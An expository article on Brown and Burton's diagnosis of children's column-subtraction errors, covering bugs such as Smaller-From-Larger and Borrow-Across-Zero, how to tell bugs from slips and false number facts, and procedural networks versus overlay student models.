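# Diagnosing a Learner's Procedure from Its Errors: Brown and Burton's Analysis of Subtraction and Its Use on AI Systems

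## How column subtraction works and what a wrong answer can reveal

Error diagnosis in arithmetic means working out, from a pupil's wrong answers, the method that produced them. Educational researchers have published lists of common errors since the 1920s. In the late 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the diagnosis far more exact. They described subtraction in enough detail for a computer to carry it out, put small faults into the description, and found that many children gave the same wrong answers, digit for digit, as one of the faulty versions. The same reasoning applies to language models, the AI systems that read and write text, and investigators can also examine the computation that produced a model's answer.

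Most of the early work concerns the subtraction of whole numbers set out in columns. This skill appealed to psychologists because they had fewer outside influences to disentangle when studying it. In *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, a study of how pupils learn such skills, VanLehn (1983) pointed out that most schoolchildren have little understanding of why the steps of subtraction work. The steps are about as remote from their everyday lives as the nonsense syllables used in early memory experiments.

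### The standard method

A *procedure* is an ordered set of steps for solving every problem of a kind, whether the steps are right or wrong. The usual American procedure for subtraction is called borrowing, or decomposition. To subtract 38 from 52, the pupil writes 52 on top and compares the digits in the right-hand column. Since 2 is smaller than 8, the pupil has to borrow, which takes two actions. The pupil reduces the top digit of the next column to the left by one, so the 5 becomes 4, and adds ten to the digit that was too small, so the 2 becomes 12. Then 12 − 8 = 4 and 4 − 3 = 1, so the answer is 14. Borrowing doesn't change the value of the top number, because five tens and two ones equal four tens and twelve ones.

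A zero makes this harder. In 306 − 138 the 6 is smaller than the 8, so the pupil must borrow, but the next column holds a 0 and has nothing to give. The pupil has to borrow across the zero:

1. Go on to the hundreds column and decrement the 3 to 2.
2. Add ten to the 0 in the tens column, making 10.
3. Decrement that 10 to 9.
4. Add ten to the 6 in the ones column, making 16.

Every column is then easy to subtract: 16 − 8 = 8, 9 − 3 = 6, and 2 − 1 = 1, so the answer is 168. On paper, many pupils combine the second and third steps by changing the 0 directly to a 9.

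VanLehn counted about ten lessons on subtraction in a typical American curriculum, spread over about three years from about the age of seven, and found one textbook that left out the lesson on borrowing from zero. Pupils also have to learn more than borrowing. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), the group's first long report on the subject, breaks subtraction into smaller skills that include lining up the two numbers, working through the columns in order and recalling single-digit differences. A pupil can get any one of these wrong by itself. For instance, a pupil who lines the numbers up on the left gets 185 − 13 = 55, because this amounts to subtracting 130 instead of 13.

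Decomposition is one of several subtraction methods. According to Ross and Pratt-Cotter, in *Subtraction in the United States*, it arrived in American schools around 1821, but for much of the nineteenth century most textbooks preferred equal additions, in which the pupil adds ten to the top digit and compensates by adding one to the next *bottom* digit. Decomposition prevailed after 1937, when the educational psychologist William Brownell tested the habit of crossing out the old digit and writing the new one above it. Pupils who did so were more accurate, and textbooks soon adopted the practice. The method matters for diagnosis because it affects which faults are possible. Defenders of equal additions noted in the 1930s that a row of zeros causes no special trouble under their method. Under decomposition, a great many of the known faults occur at zeros.

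### What a bug is

Suppose a pupil never borrows, and in each column subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. The pupil writes 26 for 52 − 38, because 8 − 2 = 6 and 5 − 3 = 2, and writes 232 for 306 − 138. The pupil also writes 26 for 58 − 32, which is correct, because the method works whenever no top digit is smaller than the one below it. Brown and Burton's group named this fault Smaller-From-Larger, and it was the most frequent single diagnosis in the tests that VanLehn tabulated.

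Smaller-From-Larger is an example of a *bug*, a small, precisely defined fault in a procedure. A bug predicts both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. The word comes from computer programming. VanLehn described bugs in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* as small, local misconceptions. They are local because the rest of the procedure stays intact. A pupil with Smaller-From-Larger still works column by column, recalls the right differences and writes each digit in its proper place.

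Three more bugs from VanLehn's glossary show how much the digits add. A pupil with Borrow-No-Decrement adds ten where it is needed but never takes anything from the column to the left. With Borrow-Across-Zero, the pupil skips over a zero to borrow from the column beyond it and leaves the zero as it was; the zero column then usually needs a borrow of its own, and the same digit goes down twice. With Borrow-From-Zero, the pupil changes the zero to a 9 but never goes on to the hundreds to pay for it. Working the same three problems by each procedure gives these answers:

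| Procedure | 58 − 32 | 52 − 38 | 306 − 138 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 26 | 14 | 168 |
| Smaller-From-Larger | 26 | 26 | 232 |
| Borrow-No-Decrement | 26 | 24 | 278 |
| Borrow-Across-Zero | 26 | 14 | 78 |
| Borrow-From-Zero | 26 | 14 | 268 |

If a teacher marks these papers only right or wrong, the pupils with the first two bugs each score one out of three, and the pupils with the last two each score two out of three. The pupils in each pair also get the same problems right, so the teacher has to look at the digits they wrote to tell all four apart.

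A missing subskill is a more specific diagnosis than a score but a less specific one than a bug. A teacher may notice that a pupil misses exactly the problems that require borrowing across a zero, and conclude that the pupil has not mastered that subskill. VanLehn granted that this diagnosis is testable, since such a pupil should miss 305 − 117 and get 315 − 117 right. The bug Borrow-Across-Zero predicts the same errors and also the specific wrong answer to 305 − 117, which is 98 instead of 188. Most rival accounts of the pupil's method would not produce 98.

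Some wrong answers come from slips or fact errors rather than bugs. A *slip* is an unintended, one-off error in carrying out a procedure. Because experts make slips too, VanLehn attributed them to noise in performance rather than gaps in knowledge. A *fact error* is a wrong result for a single-digit sum, difference or product recalled from memory, such as 7 − 3 = 5. A pupil who borrows correctly in 306 − 138 but believes that 9 − 3 is 5 will write 158. VanLehn grouped fact errors with slips, while Brown and colleagues allowed for a pupil who consistently believes a wrong fact, such as 8 + 7 = 17. It is safer to separate the two because a wrong fact, unlike a slip, may recur on every test.

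A single answer is seldom enough to tell these cases apart. Borrow-No-Decrement gives 24 for 52 − 38, but a pupil who knows the method well will also write 24 if they forget, just once, to cross out the 5.

### Classroom catalogues of errors

Researchers had found patterns in children's errors before Brown and Burton. VanLehn cited earlier investigators from Guy Buswell in 1926 to Robert Ashlock, whose book on error patterns in computation came out in 1976. Brownell also belongs to this line of work. Buswell, at the University of Chicago, compiled numbered lists of pupils' "bad habits" in each of the four operations. His habit s27 was always to borrow from the leftmost column, which gives 166 for 365 − 109. More than half a century later, VanLehn found six pupils doing the same thing.

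Teachers and supervisors used these lists. Margaret Hayes, a rural school supervisor in Craven County, North Carolina, wanted to know why pupils there stayed behind in arithmetic year after year. For *A Diagnostic Study in Arithmetic* (1928), she gave a written test to 745 children and sorted their mistakes. She then tested ninety of them individually, using a test that Buswell had devised with Lenore John. Each child worked aloud while the examiner watched, asked questions and checked off bad habits on a printed list. One entry was "subtracted minuend from subtrahend", which means taking the top number from the bottom one. Hayes found this habit in both the fourth and fifth grades. Her example from the written papers was 16 − 9 = 13, the answer that Smaller-From-Larger produces.

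Hayes said she needed two tests because the written survey, though quick to give and score, left her with only a vague picture of each child's difficulties. It showed what pupils could do, but she needed the spoken test to see how they did it, and that required an adult to spend time with each child. She also found that the printed list of habits was incomplete and added others, such as writing 06 for 6.

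Many entries in her list give only the general area of difficulty ("errors in combinations" or, under division, "errors in subtraction") and do not describe what the child does instead, so they cannot be used to predict what the child would write for a new problem. A bug must be specific enough to allow that prediction, which an investigator can then check against an ordinary written test without hearing the child think aloud.

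### The boy who wrote down the carry

Brown and Burton came to the problem by building computer tutors, work funded by American military research agencies. A tutor has to identify what a pupil is doing wrong before it can correct that pupil individually. They had been working on high-school algebra, but used arithmetic in the 1977 report to keep the examples simple. Arithmetic also showed why diagnosis is difficult, since almost any adult can add two numbers but far fewer can say what is wrong with a child's way of adding them.

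The report's best-known case is a boy whose teacher believed, for a good part of the school year, that his arithmetic was random. Here are three of his additions:

- 923 + 481 = 114
- 27,493 + 1,509 = 28,991
- 797 + 48,632 = 48,119

The correct sums are 1,404, 29,002 and 49,429. Brown and colleagues admitted that they too thought the boy erratic until they noticed how many ones there were in his answers. When a column adds up to ten or more, a pupil should write the units digit and carry the other digit to the next column. This boy wrote the digit he should have carried and dropped the units digit. In 923 + 481, the right-hand column gives 3 + 1 = 4, and he wrote 4. The middle column gives 2 + 8 = 10 and the left-hand column gives 9 + 4 = 13, and he wrote the 1 from each. That makes 114, and the same procedure produces his other two answers.

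The fault affected everything he did that relied on addition. One word problem asked how far a family would have driven in all if they had already gone 2,975 miles and had 1,828 left. The boy knew to add the two numbers, did the sum on scratch paper and handed in 3,191. His teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. In multiplication he treated the columns much as he did in addition. For 68 × 46, he took 8 × 6 = 48 and wrote the 4, then took 6 × 4 = 24 and wrote the 2, giving 24.

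His correct answer to 17 + 8 did not fit the diagnosis, because that sum requires a carry. Brown and colleagues suggested that he did small sums another way, perhaps by counting up on his fingers. That is plausible for a child of that age, but it is a guess made to save the diagnosis, and an investigator who allows too many such guesses can explain anything. The longer sums make the diagnosis convincing, because one short rule produces every digit of several large and otherwise baffling answers.

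In their 1977 report, Brown and colleagues concluded from cases like this that pupils are "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedures. Teachers commonly assume instead that children go wrong because they follow procedures badly. According to a chapter in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education* (1982), a pupil who has learned a wrong procedure needs "debugging" rather than another explanation of the right one. Explaining word problems to the boy would not have helped him.

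Some independent evidence supports the thesis. In *Identification And Remediation Of Children's Errors In Subtraction*, researchers watched and questioned 56 third-graders as they subtracted, and found that those in difficulty either borrowed incorrectly or took the smaller digit from the larger. They tried simple remedies with another 80 children, but neither promising rewards for accuracy nor telling the children to borrow significantly increased correct answers. If carelessness had been the main problem, the rewards should have helped, though failure to find an effect is weak evidence by itself. Brown and colleagues presented the thesis in 1977 as drawn from their own experience with pupils. In 1983, VanLehn published a tally of 1,147 children's tests, in which a computer program had traced the errors of about a third of the children to bugs.

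## Telling rule-based errors from slips, faulty recall and guesses

A wrong answer in column subtraction can come from a faulty rule, a slip, faulty recall of a number fact, or a guess. Only a faulty rule is a bug, so anyone looking for a pupil's bug has to set the other errors aside. In West's 1971 scheme for diagnostic teaching, which Brown and colleagues cited, the teacher first separates conceptual errors from careless ones, then identifies the exact conceptual error, finds its cause and corrects it.

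Many failures of recall don't repeat, but recall errors follow strong patterns, and some learners consistently recall the same false fact. The common assumption that errors of memory are random and errors of procedure are systematic is therefore only partly right. VanLehn made roughly this distinction when he grouped fact errors with slips and tested his theory only on the systematic errors.

A better way to tell a faulty rule from a false fact is to check what the error depends on. A faulty rule produces errors in problems with a particular structure, for instance when the pupil has to borrow from a column with a zero on top, whatever the other digits are. A false fact produces an error whenever the pupil combines two particular digits, in any problem.

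| Source of the error | What it depends on | Same problem again | New problems | Digits of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty rule | A structural feature of the problem | Same wrong answer | Wrong wherever the feature affects the answer | All follow from one altered procedure |
| Slip | The circumstances of the moment | Usually right | No spread | Right except for the effect of one misplaced or missing step |
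| Faulty recall, stable | A particular pair of digits | Same wrong digit | Wrong wherever the pair occurs | Right except where the pair occurs |
| Faulty recall, momentary | The pair of digits and what the person recalled recently | Often right | Little spread | Often the answer to a neighbouring fact |
| Guess | Little or nothing in the working | Often a different answer | No consistent pattern | No procedure accounts for them |

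### Why psychologists treat slips as noise

Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) draws on about 1,000 incidents to explain slips, 200 from his own collection and the rest from earlier researchers and accident reports. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* distinguishes a slip, which departs from the person's current intention, from a mistake, which departs from a suitable route to the goal. A bug is a mistake in this sense, because the pupil does what they intended.

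Norman's explanation begins with schemas, organised units of memory that each control a small part of an action. An intention is the schema at the top. It activates the schemas for the component steps, and each of these takes effect when it is active enough and the situation matches its conditions well enough. The match need not be exact. Most of a practised action therefore runs without attention, and it can fail in three places:

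- *The intention.* The person misreads the situation, like the man who reached up to take off glasses he wasn't wearing.
- *Activation.* A step loses its activation and drops out, as when someone forgets to put the water in the coffee maker. Or a stronger habit takes over, which Norman called a capture error. One person counting photocopies went "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King" after a spell of playing cards.
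- *Triggering.* A step takes effect at the wrong time, or never. Someone who was thinking about lunch while arranging a meeting typed "can we eat" for "can we meet".

The same failures can occur in written subtraction. A pupil who adds ten to the top digit and forgets to reduce its neighbour has omitted a step. If a pupil has just finished a page of additions and then adds instead of subtracting in one problem on a page of subtractions, that is probably a capture error.

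Norman found that any large collection of slips falls into patterns, and that most slips have several causes at once. These causes include what the person was thinking about and which habits they had used recently, neither of which is recorded on a sheet of answers. An investigator who has only the sheet can therefore say what a slip is likely to look like, but not where it will occur. This is another reason to treat slips as noise, besides VanLehn's point that experts make them too. Diagnostic programs still have to allow for slips when matching a pupil's answers to a bug. For a different purpose, such as designing a cockpit, slips would be the main subject.

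Norman's account also suggests a practical test, which is to ask the pupil to check the work. People notice a slip by comparing what they did with what they intended. A pupil who forgot to cross out a digit may see the omission, but a pupil with a bug will find nothing wrong, because the work matches the intention. The test can fail because people don't always notice their slips. One speaker in Norman's collection said "badminton" when he meant table tennis, repeated it when his listener looked puzzled, and noticed only when the listener said the word back to him. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a person who forgets both the step and the intention has no intention to compare the work with.

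### Patterns in recalled number facts

The main evidence that failures of memory are not random comes from an experiment that Campbell and Graham published in 1985 and Dallaway (1994) reanalysed in *Dynamics of Arithmetic*. If the failures were random, wrong answers to 7 × 8 would be scattered over many numbers. Sixty adults saw two digits on a screen and gave the product as quickly and accurately as they could. They worked through four blocks of 36 problems, covering the multiplication table from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. Of the 8,640 answers, about 660 (7.65%) were wrong.

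About 79% of those errors were what psychologists call operand errors, in which the wrong answer is the right answer to another problem that shares one of the digits, such as 7 × 8 = 48, which is the answer to 6 × 8. Another 13.5% were products from elsewhere in the table, and only 7.4% were numbers that don't occur in the table, such as 13. People picking wrong products at random would make operand errors less than half the time, because the table holds 31 different products and, for any given problem, at most 14 of the other 30 are answers to problems that share a digit with it. Most of the operand errors were also close in size to the correct product. Harley found much the same in 1991 with 42 adults, 86% of whose errors were operand errors.

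These people probably did not believe their wrong answers. Campbell and Clark (1989), in *Time Course of Error Priming in Number-Fact Retrieval*, tested 192 adults under similar pressure for speed and noted that adults almost always detect their errors on such problems. Someone who says 42 for 6 × 8 and at once realises that it is wrong has made a slip, though one with a very regular form, and has not learned a false fact.

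Campbell and Clark also showed that these errors depend on recent answers. Each block in their experiment contained 31 problems with 31 different products, in random order. If earlier answers had no influence, a wrong answer such as 42 would be equally likely to match the correct answer at any of the other 30 positions in the block. Wrong answers matched an answer from the previous ten problems 35% to 72% more often than this chance level, depending on the conditions. For example, a person who has answered 42 to 6 × 7 is more likely to give 42 for 6 × 8 soon afterwards. The effect was strongest after about 30 seconds, when matches were two to three times as frequent as chance predicts, and then it faded. Matches with the immediately preceding problem, however, were below chance in three of the four conditions, and Campbell and Clark concluded that people briefly suppress an answer they have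 just given.

A person's recall errors can follow a pattern without recurring when the same problem is repeated. Someone checking only for recurrence would class these errors as random, and someone checking only for patterns in the digits would class them with bugs. This evidence comes from adults answering multiplication problems against the clock, and children working subtractions on paper may make such errors at a different rate.

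### How a child comes to hold a false fact

In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler (1988) proposed an explanation for the wrong answers, extending a computer simulation of children's addition that he and Shrager described in 1984. In this account, memory links each problem, with varying strength, to several answers, some of them wrong. A young child's memory links 5 + 3 to 6, 7 and 9 as well as to 8.

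When the simulation retrieves an answer, the probability of each answer is its strength divided by the total strength of all the answers to the problem. For 2 + 1, the link to 3 has a strength of 0.80 out of a total of 1.00, so the simulation retrieves 3 on 80% of attempts. It outputs the retrieved answer only if the answer's strength meets a confidence threshold. Otherwise it selects a strategy again, and may count instead.

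Siegler called the distribution of strengths peaked when one answer holds most of the strength, and flat when several share it. A child with a flat distribution for 8 + 7 might answer 15, 16 and 17 on different days. A child whose distribution peaks at 17 would give 17 nearly every time, which is what Brown and colleagues meant by a stable false fact.

Practice shapes the distributions, because the simulation strengthens the link between a problem and whatever answer it produces, right or wrong. A child who can't yet recall 8 × 4 may add 4s, and may get 28 or 36 by adding seven or nine of them instead of eight. A small addition error may give 33. Siegler reported that children make the same kinds of error when they later recall products from memory, and so do adults under time pressure. On this account, a slip in counting can create a lasting association between a problem and a wrong answer.

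However, the simulation usually recovers from a bad start. According to Dallaway, a correct answer in the multiplication version adds twice as much strength as a wrong one. Siegler's example of recovery was 8 × 9, which his simulation got wrong on eight of its first ten attempts. If children learn in the same way, stable false facts should be less common than facts the child wavers on.

Siegler found that the products children most often get wrong by repeated addition are also the ones they most often recall wrongly. His account predicts this, but large products could also just be harder by either method.

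Counting also makes it harder to tell a wrong fact from a faulty rule. *Common Errors in Mental Computation of Students in Grades 3-10* (McIntosh, 2002) reports that the most common wrong answer to whole-number additions and subtractions done in the head was one away from the correct answer. For 27 − 9, pupils in Grades 3 and 4 gave 98 wrong answers, and 51 of them were 17 or 19. Some of these pupils may have miscounted once. But a pupil who counts back nine numbers and includes the 27 will reach 19 every time, and a pupil who takes away ten and doesn't know to put one back will always get 17. Both are faulty rules that would also put the pupil one out on many other problems.

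A tally pooled over a whole class can't distinguish these cases. Siegler had found a similar problem with the times young children took to add. The average times fitted the theory that every child counts up from the larger number, but when he asked the children how they solved each problem, they reported using that method on only 36% of trials. To find out which pupils had a faulty rule for 27 − 9, McIntosh would have needed each pupil's answers to several related problems.

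### What spreads and what doesn't

Some of the clearest evidence that rules and facts behave differently comes from people with brain damage. McCloskey, Aliminosa and Sokol, whose work Dallaway reviewed, retrained a patient, JG, on a few multiplications, including 0 × 8 and 0 × 9. JG then answered 139 of 140 other zero problems correctly. On ordinary facts, practice at 2 × 7 also improved 7 × 2, but JG answered only 5 of 355 untrained problems correctly. A second patient, PS, at first answered nearly all the zero problems as if 0 × N were N, then suddenly got almost all of them right.

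JG and PS seem to have used a single rule for problems containing zero, which they could lose or regain as a whole, and to have recalled the other products as separate facts. Two patients are limited evidence for a general claim, but the contrast in JG's scores is too large to be due to chance. Healthy adults make the same zero error. In Harley's experiment, which included zeros and ones, about 11% of all errors took the form 0 × N = N. Even a test of memorised tables can therefore reveal a rule-based error, which an investigator can recognise because it affects every value of N.

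The rule doesn't explain every error with zero. People also give 1 for 0 × 1, although the rule that one times any number is that number would produce 0.

Brown and colleagues described another error that could look like a false fact. A pupil might write 9s so badly that he later reads them as 7s. He would misread only the 9s he wrote himself, such as when borrowing across a zero, and not the printed ones.

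### How guesses differ

A guess at a number fact can be very hard to distinguish from faulty recall. Siegler's multiplication model, as Dallaway described it, includes a step called sophisticated guessing, in which the simulation retrieves an answer and states it without checking whether it meets the confidence threshold. Such a guess draws on the same associations as ordinary recall, so it produces the same kinds of wrong answer.

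Guesses at longer subtractions are easier to recognise. If a pupil chose three-digit answers at random, the chance of matching the answer a given bug predicts would be 1 in 900 on one problem and 1 in 810,000 on two problems out of two. Real pupils guess more sensibly and will sometimes match a predicted answer, but a long run of matches is still unlikely. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a guesser would pick the bug's answer a quarter of the time.

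Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, called a child's errors systematic if some procedure produces them. Read literally, this definition would count almost any errors as systematic, since a procedure with enough false facts in it can produce any set of answers. In practice, they accepted a bug only if it generated the answers to an entire test, and nearly all the procedures they found were minor variations on the correct one.

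### Sorting one pupil's answers

The following invented pupil has one bug and one false fact, and made one slip. The same problem appears twice.

| Problem | Pupil's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 68 − 25 | 42 | 43 |
| 503 − 218 | 385 | 285 |
| 74 − 36 | 38 | 38 |
| 81 − 46 | 45 | 35 |
| 604 − 372 | 232 | 232 |
| 92 − 57 | 25 | 35 |
| 406 − 129 | 377 | 277 |
| 81 − 46 | 35 | 35 |

The bug Borrow-From-Zero accounts for the errors in 503 − 218 and 406 − 129. The pupil's answers, 385 and 377, are both 100 too large, and both problems require borrowing from a column with a zero on top. The pupil changes the 0 to a 9 but never reduces the hundreds. The tens digits confirm this, because 9 − 1 = 8 and 9 − 2 = 7. A pupil with Borrow-No-Decrement would have written 395 and 387. The bug has no effect on 604 − 372, because the pupil borrows from the 6 rather than from the zero. Misremembered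 subtraction facts could also explain the two errors, but it would take two of them, 4 − 2 = 3 and 3 − 1 = 3.

The slip is in the first 81 − 46, where the pupil added ten to the 1 but forgot to reduce the 8. The second attempt is right, and so is 74 − 36, which needs the same steps.

That leaves 68 − 25, where the answer is one too small, and 92 − 57, where it is ten too small. In 92 − 57 the pupil borrows and reduces the 9 to 8, so both problems contain 8 − 5, and in both the pupil writes 2. The pupil correctly subtracts other pairs of digits that differ by three, such as 6 − 3 in 74 − 36 and 10 − 7 in 604 − 372, so the likely explanation is the false fact 8 − 5 = 2. The two errors might still be slips. A further problem such as 85 − 52 would help to settle this, because the false fact predicts 23 instead of 33.

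Real answers can be harder to sort, even for an expert. VanLehn printed eight answers from a pupil who had Borrow-Across-Zero and also wrote 24 for 34 − 14 and 244 for 251 − 47. He attributed these two errors to a second bug, Diff-N-N=N, in which the pupil subtracts a digit from itself and writes that digit instead of zero. But the wrong column in both problems is 4 − 4 (in 251 − 47, this is after borrowing from the 5), so the false fact 4 − 4 = 4 would explain the errors just as well.

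Another of the pupil's answers supports the false-fact explanation. In 306 − 138, Borrow-Across-Zero reduces the hundreds digit from 3 to 1, which leaves 1 − 1 in that column. If the pupil also had Diff-N-N=N, the answer should be 178, but the pupil wrote 78. VanLehn's diagnosis may still be correct, since the pupil may have treated the leftmost column differently. The problem 57 − 27 would distinguish the two explanations, because Diff-N-N=N gives 37 and the false fact gives the correct answer, 30.

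## Writing the skill down so that its faults can be simulated

To find out whether a pupil has a particular bug, an investigator has to know what answer the bug would produce for each problem. People often predict these answers wrongly. Brown and colleagues noticed that people tend to think of one sample problem and consider only the steps it uses, so they miss the bug's effects in other problems, where the faulty step may serve a different purpose or come up several times. Brown and Burton therefore had a computer work the problems with the fault in place. This required a description of the skill that a computer could run and that they could alter one step at a time.

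### Procedural networks

Brown and Burton called this description a procedural network. It divides a skill into sub-procedures and records which ones call which others. Each sub-procedure has an intent, the job it has to do, such as finding the sum of a column. It also has one or more methods, short programs for doing that job. A method usually calls other sub-procedures and combines their results.

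A sub-procedure may need several methods because people do the same job in different ways. In the usual method of addition, the pupil works from right to left and writes each carry above the next column. In another, the pupil works from left to right, writes each carry below the answer, one column to the left, and adds the carries in afterwards. For 328 + 917, the second method first gives 235, with a 1 below the thousands place and another below the tens. Adding 1010 to 235 gives 1245. Both methods sum a column and write a digit in the answer, so the network contains these sub-procedures only once, with links from both methods.

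The breakdown of the skill stops at primitives, the actions the description takes for granted, such as recognising a digit, writing one, or telling left from right. Below this level the program need not resemble the child. A child doesn't recall that 9 − 2 is 7 in the way a computer looks it up in a table, but this doesn't affect the diagnosis as long as the program does the lookup at the same points as the child and gets the same results.

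With only correct methods, the network is a program that adds or subtracts. To represent faults, Brown and colleagues attached faulty versions to the sub-procedures, on average two or three for each correct version. The computer can switch in any of these and run the rest of the network as before. In one faulty version of addition, the pupil never clears the carry after using it. In 328 + 917, the ones column gives 15, so the pupil writes 5 and carries 1. The tens column gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The hundreds column should give 12, but the old carry makes it 13, so the answer is 1345. A child who keeps track of carries on their fingers and forgets to fold the fingers back down would make this mistake.

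### One problem under several bugs

In the subtraction network, the top sub-procedure sets up the problem and then goes through the columns. For each column it may call sub-procedures for borrowing, which find the column to borrow from and change a 0 to a 9 where necessary. Brown and colleagues ran the network on 15300 − 9522, where the top digit is smaller than the bottom one in four of the five columns, and showed how much the answers can vary.

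A pupil using the standard method borrows for the ones column across the zero in the tens, which reduces the 3 in the hundreds to 2 and turns the tens digit into 9. The pupil then borrows from the 5 for the hundreds column and from the 1 for the thousands column, and gets the correct answer, 5778. The table shows the working in each column under the standard method and eight faulty versions.

| Version | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Ones | Answer |
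|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 0 | 14 − 9 = 5 | 12 − 5 = 7 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5778 |
| Smaller-From-Larger | 1 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 14222 |
| Borrow-No-Decrement | 1 | 15 − 9 = 6 | 13 − 5 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 16888 |
| Borrow-From-Zero | 0 | 14 − 9 = 5 | 13 − 5 = 8 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5878 |
| Borrow-Across-Zero | 0 | 14 − 9 = 5 | 11 − 5 = 6 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5688 |
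| Changes the 0 to 10 but forgets to reduce it to 9 | 0 | 14 − 9 = 5 | 12 − 5 = 7 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5788 |
| Borrows from the bottom digit when the top one is 0 | 0 | 14 − 9 = 5 | 12 − 5 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5798 |
| Never reduces a top digit that has a blank below it | 1 | 14 − 9 = 5 | 12 − 5 = 7 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 15778 |
| Adds 1 to the next top digit instead of taking 1 away | 2 | 16 − 9 = 7 | 14 − 5 = 9 | 11 − 2 = 9 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 27998 |

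Under Borrow-Across-Zero, the hundreds column becomes 11 − 5 because the pupil has reduced the 3 twice. Four of the wrong answers (5788, 5798, 5878 and 5688) are within 100 of the correct one. A teacher could easily mistake them for slips, but each follows from a specific fault in handling the zero.

Brown and colleagues listed 26 faults and combinations of faults for this problem, which give 25 different wrong answers. In one combination, the pupil borrows correctly in the ones column but takes the smaller digit from the larger in every other column. After the borrow, the remaining columns give 9 − 2 = 7, 5 − 2 = 3, 9 − 5 = 4 and 1, so the answer is 14378. The only answer that occurs twice is 14222, which comes from both Smaller-From-Larger and a variant in which the pupil also treats a 10 at the left-hand end of the top number as a single digit. The two faults give the same answer here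 because the top number begins with 15 rather than 10. They would differ on 103 − 52, where Smaller-From-Larger gives 151 and the variant gives the correct answer, 51.

### Why one fault can spoil several skills

Shared sub-procedures also explain why the boy who wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit went wrong in multiplication as well as in addition. The two skills use the same sub-procedure to handle a two-digit result, so a fault in it appears in both.

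His answer of 24 to 68 × 46 depends on a second fault too, his habit of multiplying column by column as if adding. The network can run the two faults separately:

- *Column-by-column multiplication with correct carrying.* The ones give 8 × 6 = 48, so the pupil writes 8 and carries 4. The tens give 6 × 4 + 4 = 28, and the answer is 288.
- *Ordinary long multiplication with the carry fault.* Multiplying 68 by 6 gives 48 and 36, from which the pupil keeps the 4 and the 3 and writes 34. Multiplying by 4 gives 32 and 24, from which the pupil writes 23, one place to the left. The sum of 34 and 230 is 264.

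The boy's 24 matches neither, so both faults are needed to explain his multiplication. If a teacher corrected only his carrying, his additions and his word problem would be correct, but he would still get 68 × 46 wrong, writing 288 instead of 3128.

### Steps that the description leaves out

The computer can only put a fault into a step that the network contains. Brown and colleagues therefore required the description to include everything that a pupil could misunderstand, even things that a competent adult does without noticing. Their example was a pupil who misreads his own 9s as 7s. In 15300 − 9522, he correctly changes the 0 in the tens column to a 9, reads it back as a 7, and subtracts 2 to get 5, so his answer is 5758. If the network has no step for reading back a digit, no faulty version of it can produce this answer the way the pupil did.

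Such a program may still produce a diagnosis. It could, for example, attribute 5758 to the false fact 9 − 2 = 5, and a teacher would then drill the pupil on a fact he already knew. VanLehn (1987) warned in *Student Modelling* that when a pupil's bug is missing from the list, a program will try to fit the answers with some combination of other bugs, and the result may be completely wrong.

One entry in the list for 15300 − 9522 shows how detailed the description must be. Brown and colleagues gave 8748 as the answer of a pupil who confuses 6 and 9 when reading. Misreading only the printed 9 turns the problem into 15300 − 6522, which gives 8778. To get 8748, the pupil must also misread the 9 he wrote above the zero in the tens column, making that column 6 − 2 = 4. The reading step therefore has to apply to the pupil's own corrections as well as to the printed problem.

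R. M. Young and T. O'Shea met the same difficulty in a different kind of model, published in 1981. According to du Boulay's *Errors in Childrens Subtraction* (1985), a set of exercises for students at the University of Sussex, their first version treated reducing the next digit by one as a single built-in action. The program always performed this action correctly, so it could not reproduce pupils' errors in it. To account for Brown and Burton's data, Young and O'Shea had to break the action into several rules, which they could then alter. Brown and colleagues had described the equivalent remedy for a network, inserting a new sub-procedure wherever a detail turns out to matter. Investigators usually discover that they need to do this only when a pupil makes consistent errors that match nothing on the list.

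### Describing a pupil by what is missing

Many tutoring programs of the period used a simpler description, called an overlay, which listed the parts of an expert's knowledge that each pupil had. Carr and Goldstein set it out in *Overlays* (1977) for WUSOR-II, a program that coached people playing the computer game Wumpus. In Wumpus, the player hunts a beast through a maze of caves and has to work out which caves are dangerous. WUSOR-II contained an expert program for the game and, for each skill that program used, a hypothesis about whether the player had it. A set of rules revised these hypotheses as evidence came in.

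VanLehn compared an overlay to a sheet of paper with holes in it, laid over the expert's knowledge so that only some of it shows through. Some versions replace the holes with weights, such as 1.0 for a mastered skill and 0.5 for a partly mastered one. Overlays were the most common kind of student model in the roughly twenty systems VanLehn surveyed in 1987. They can be built without first collecting a list of errors, and they suit a game like Wumpus, where a weak player may simply fail to use a line of reasoning.

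An overlay can represent what VanLehn called a missing conception, something the expert knows and the pupil doesn't, but not a misconception, something the pupil believes and the expert doesn't. It can still represent some bugs, because they are just omissions. Borrow-No-Decrement, for example, is the standard method with one step left out, so an overlay that listed this step separately could produce 16888 for 15300 − 9522. But another pupil in Brown and colleagues' list treats a 1 as a 10 when borrowing from it, and so writes 95778. Removing parts of the correct method can't produce that leading 9.

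### Describing a pupil by deviations

Brown and Burton's network can represent both kinds of fault, since a faulty version may omit, add or replace a step. It models the pupil as having the expert's skill with a few deviations. Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989), in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*, saw a main advantage in the deviations being fairly independent, so that a program can use them singly or together.

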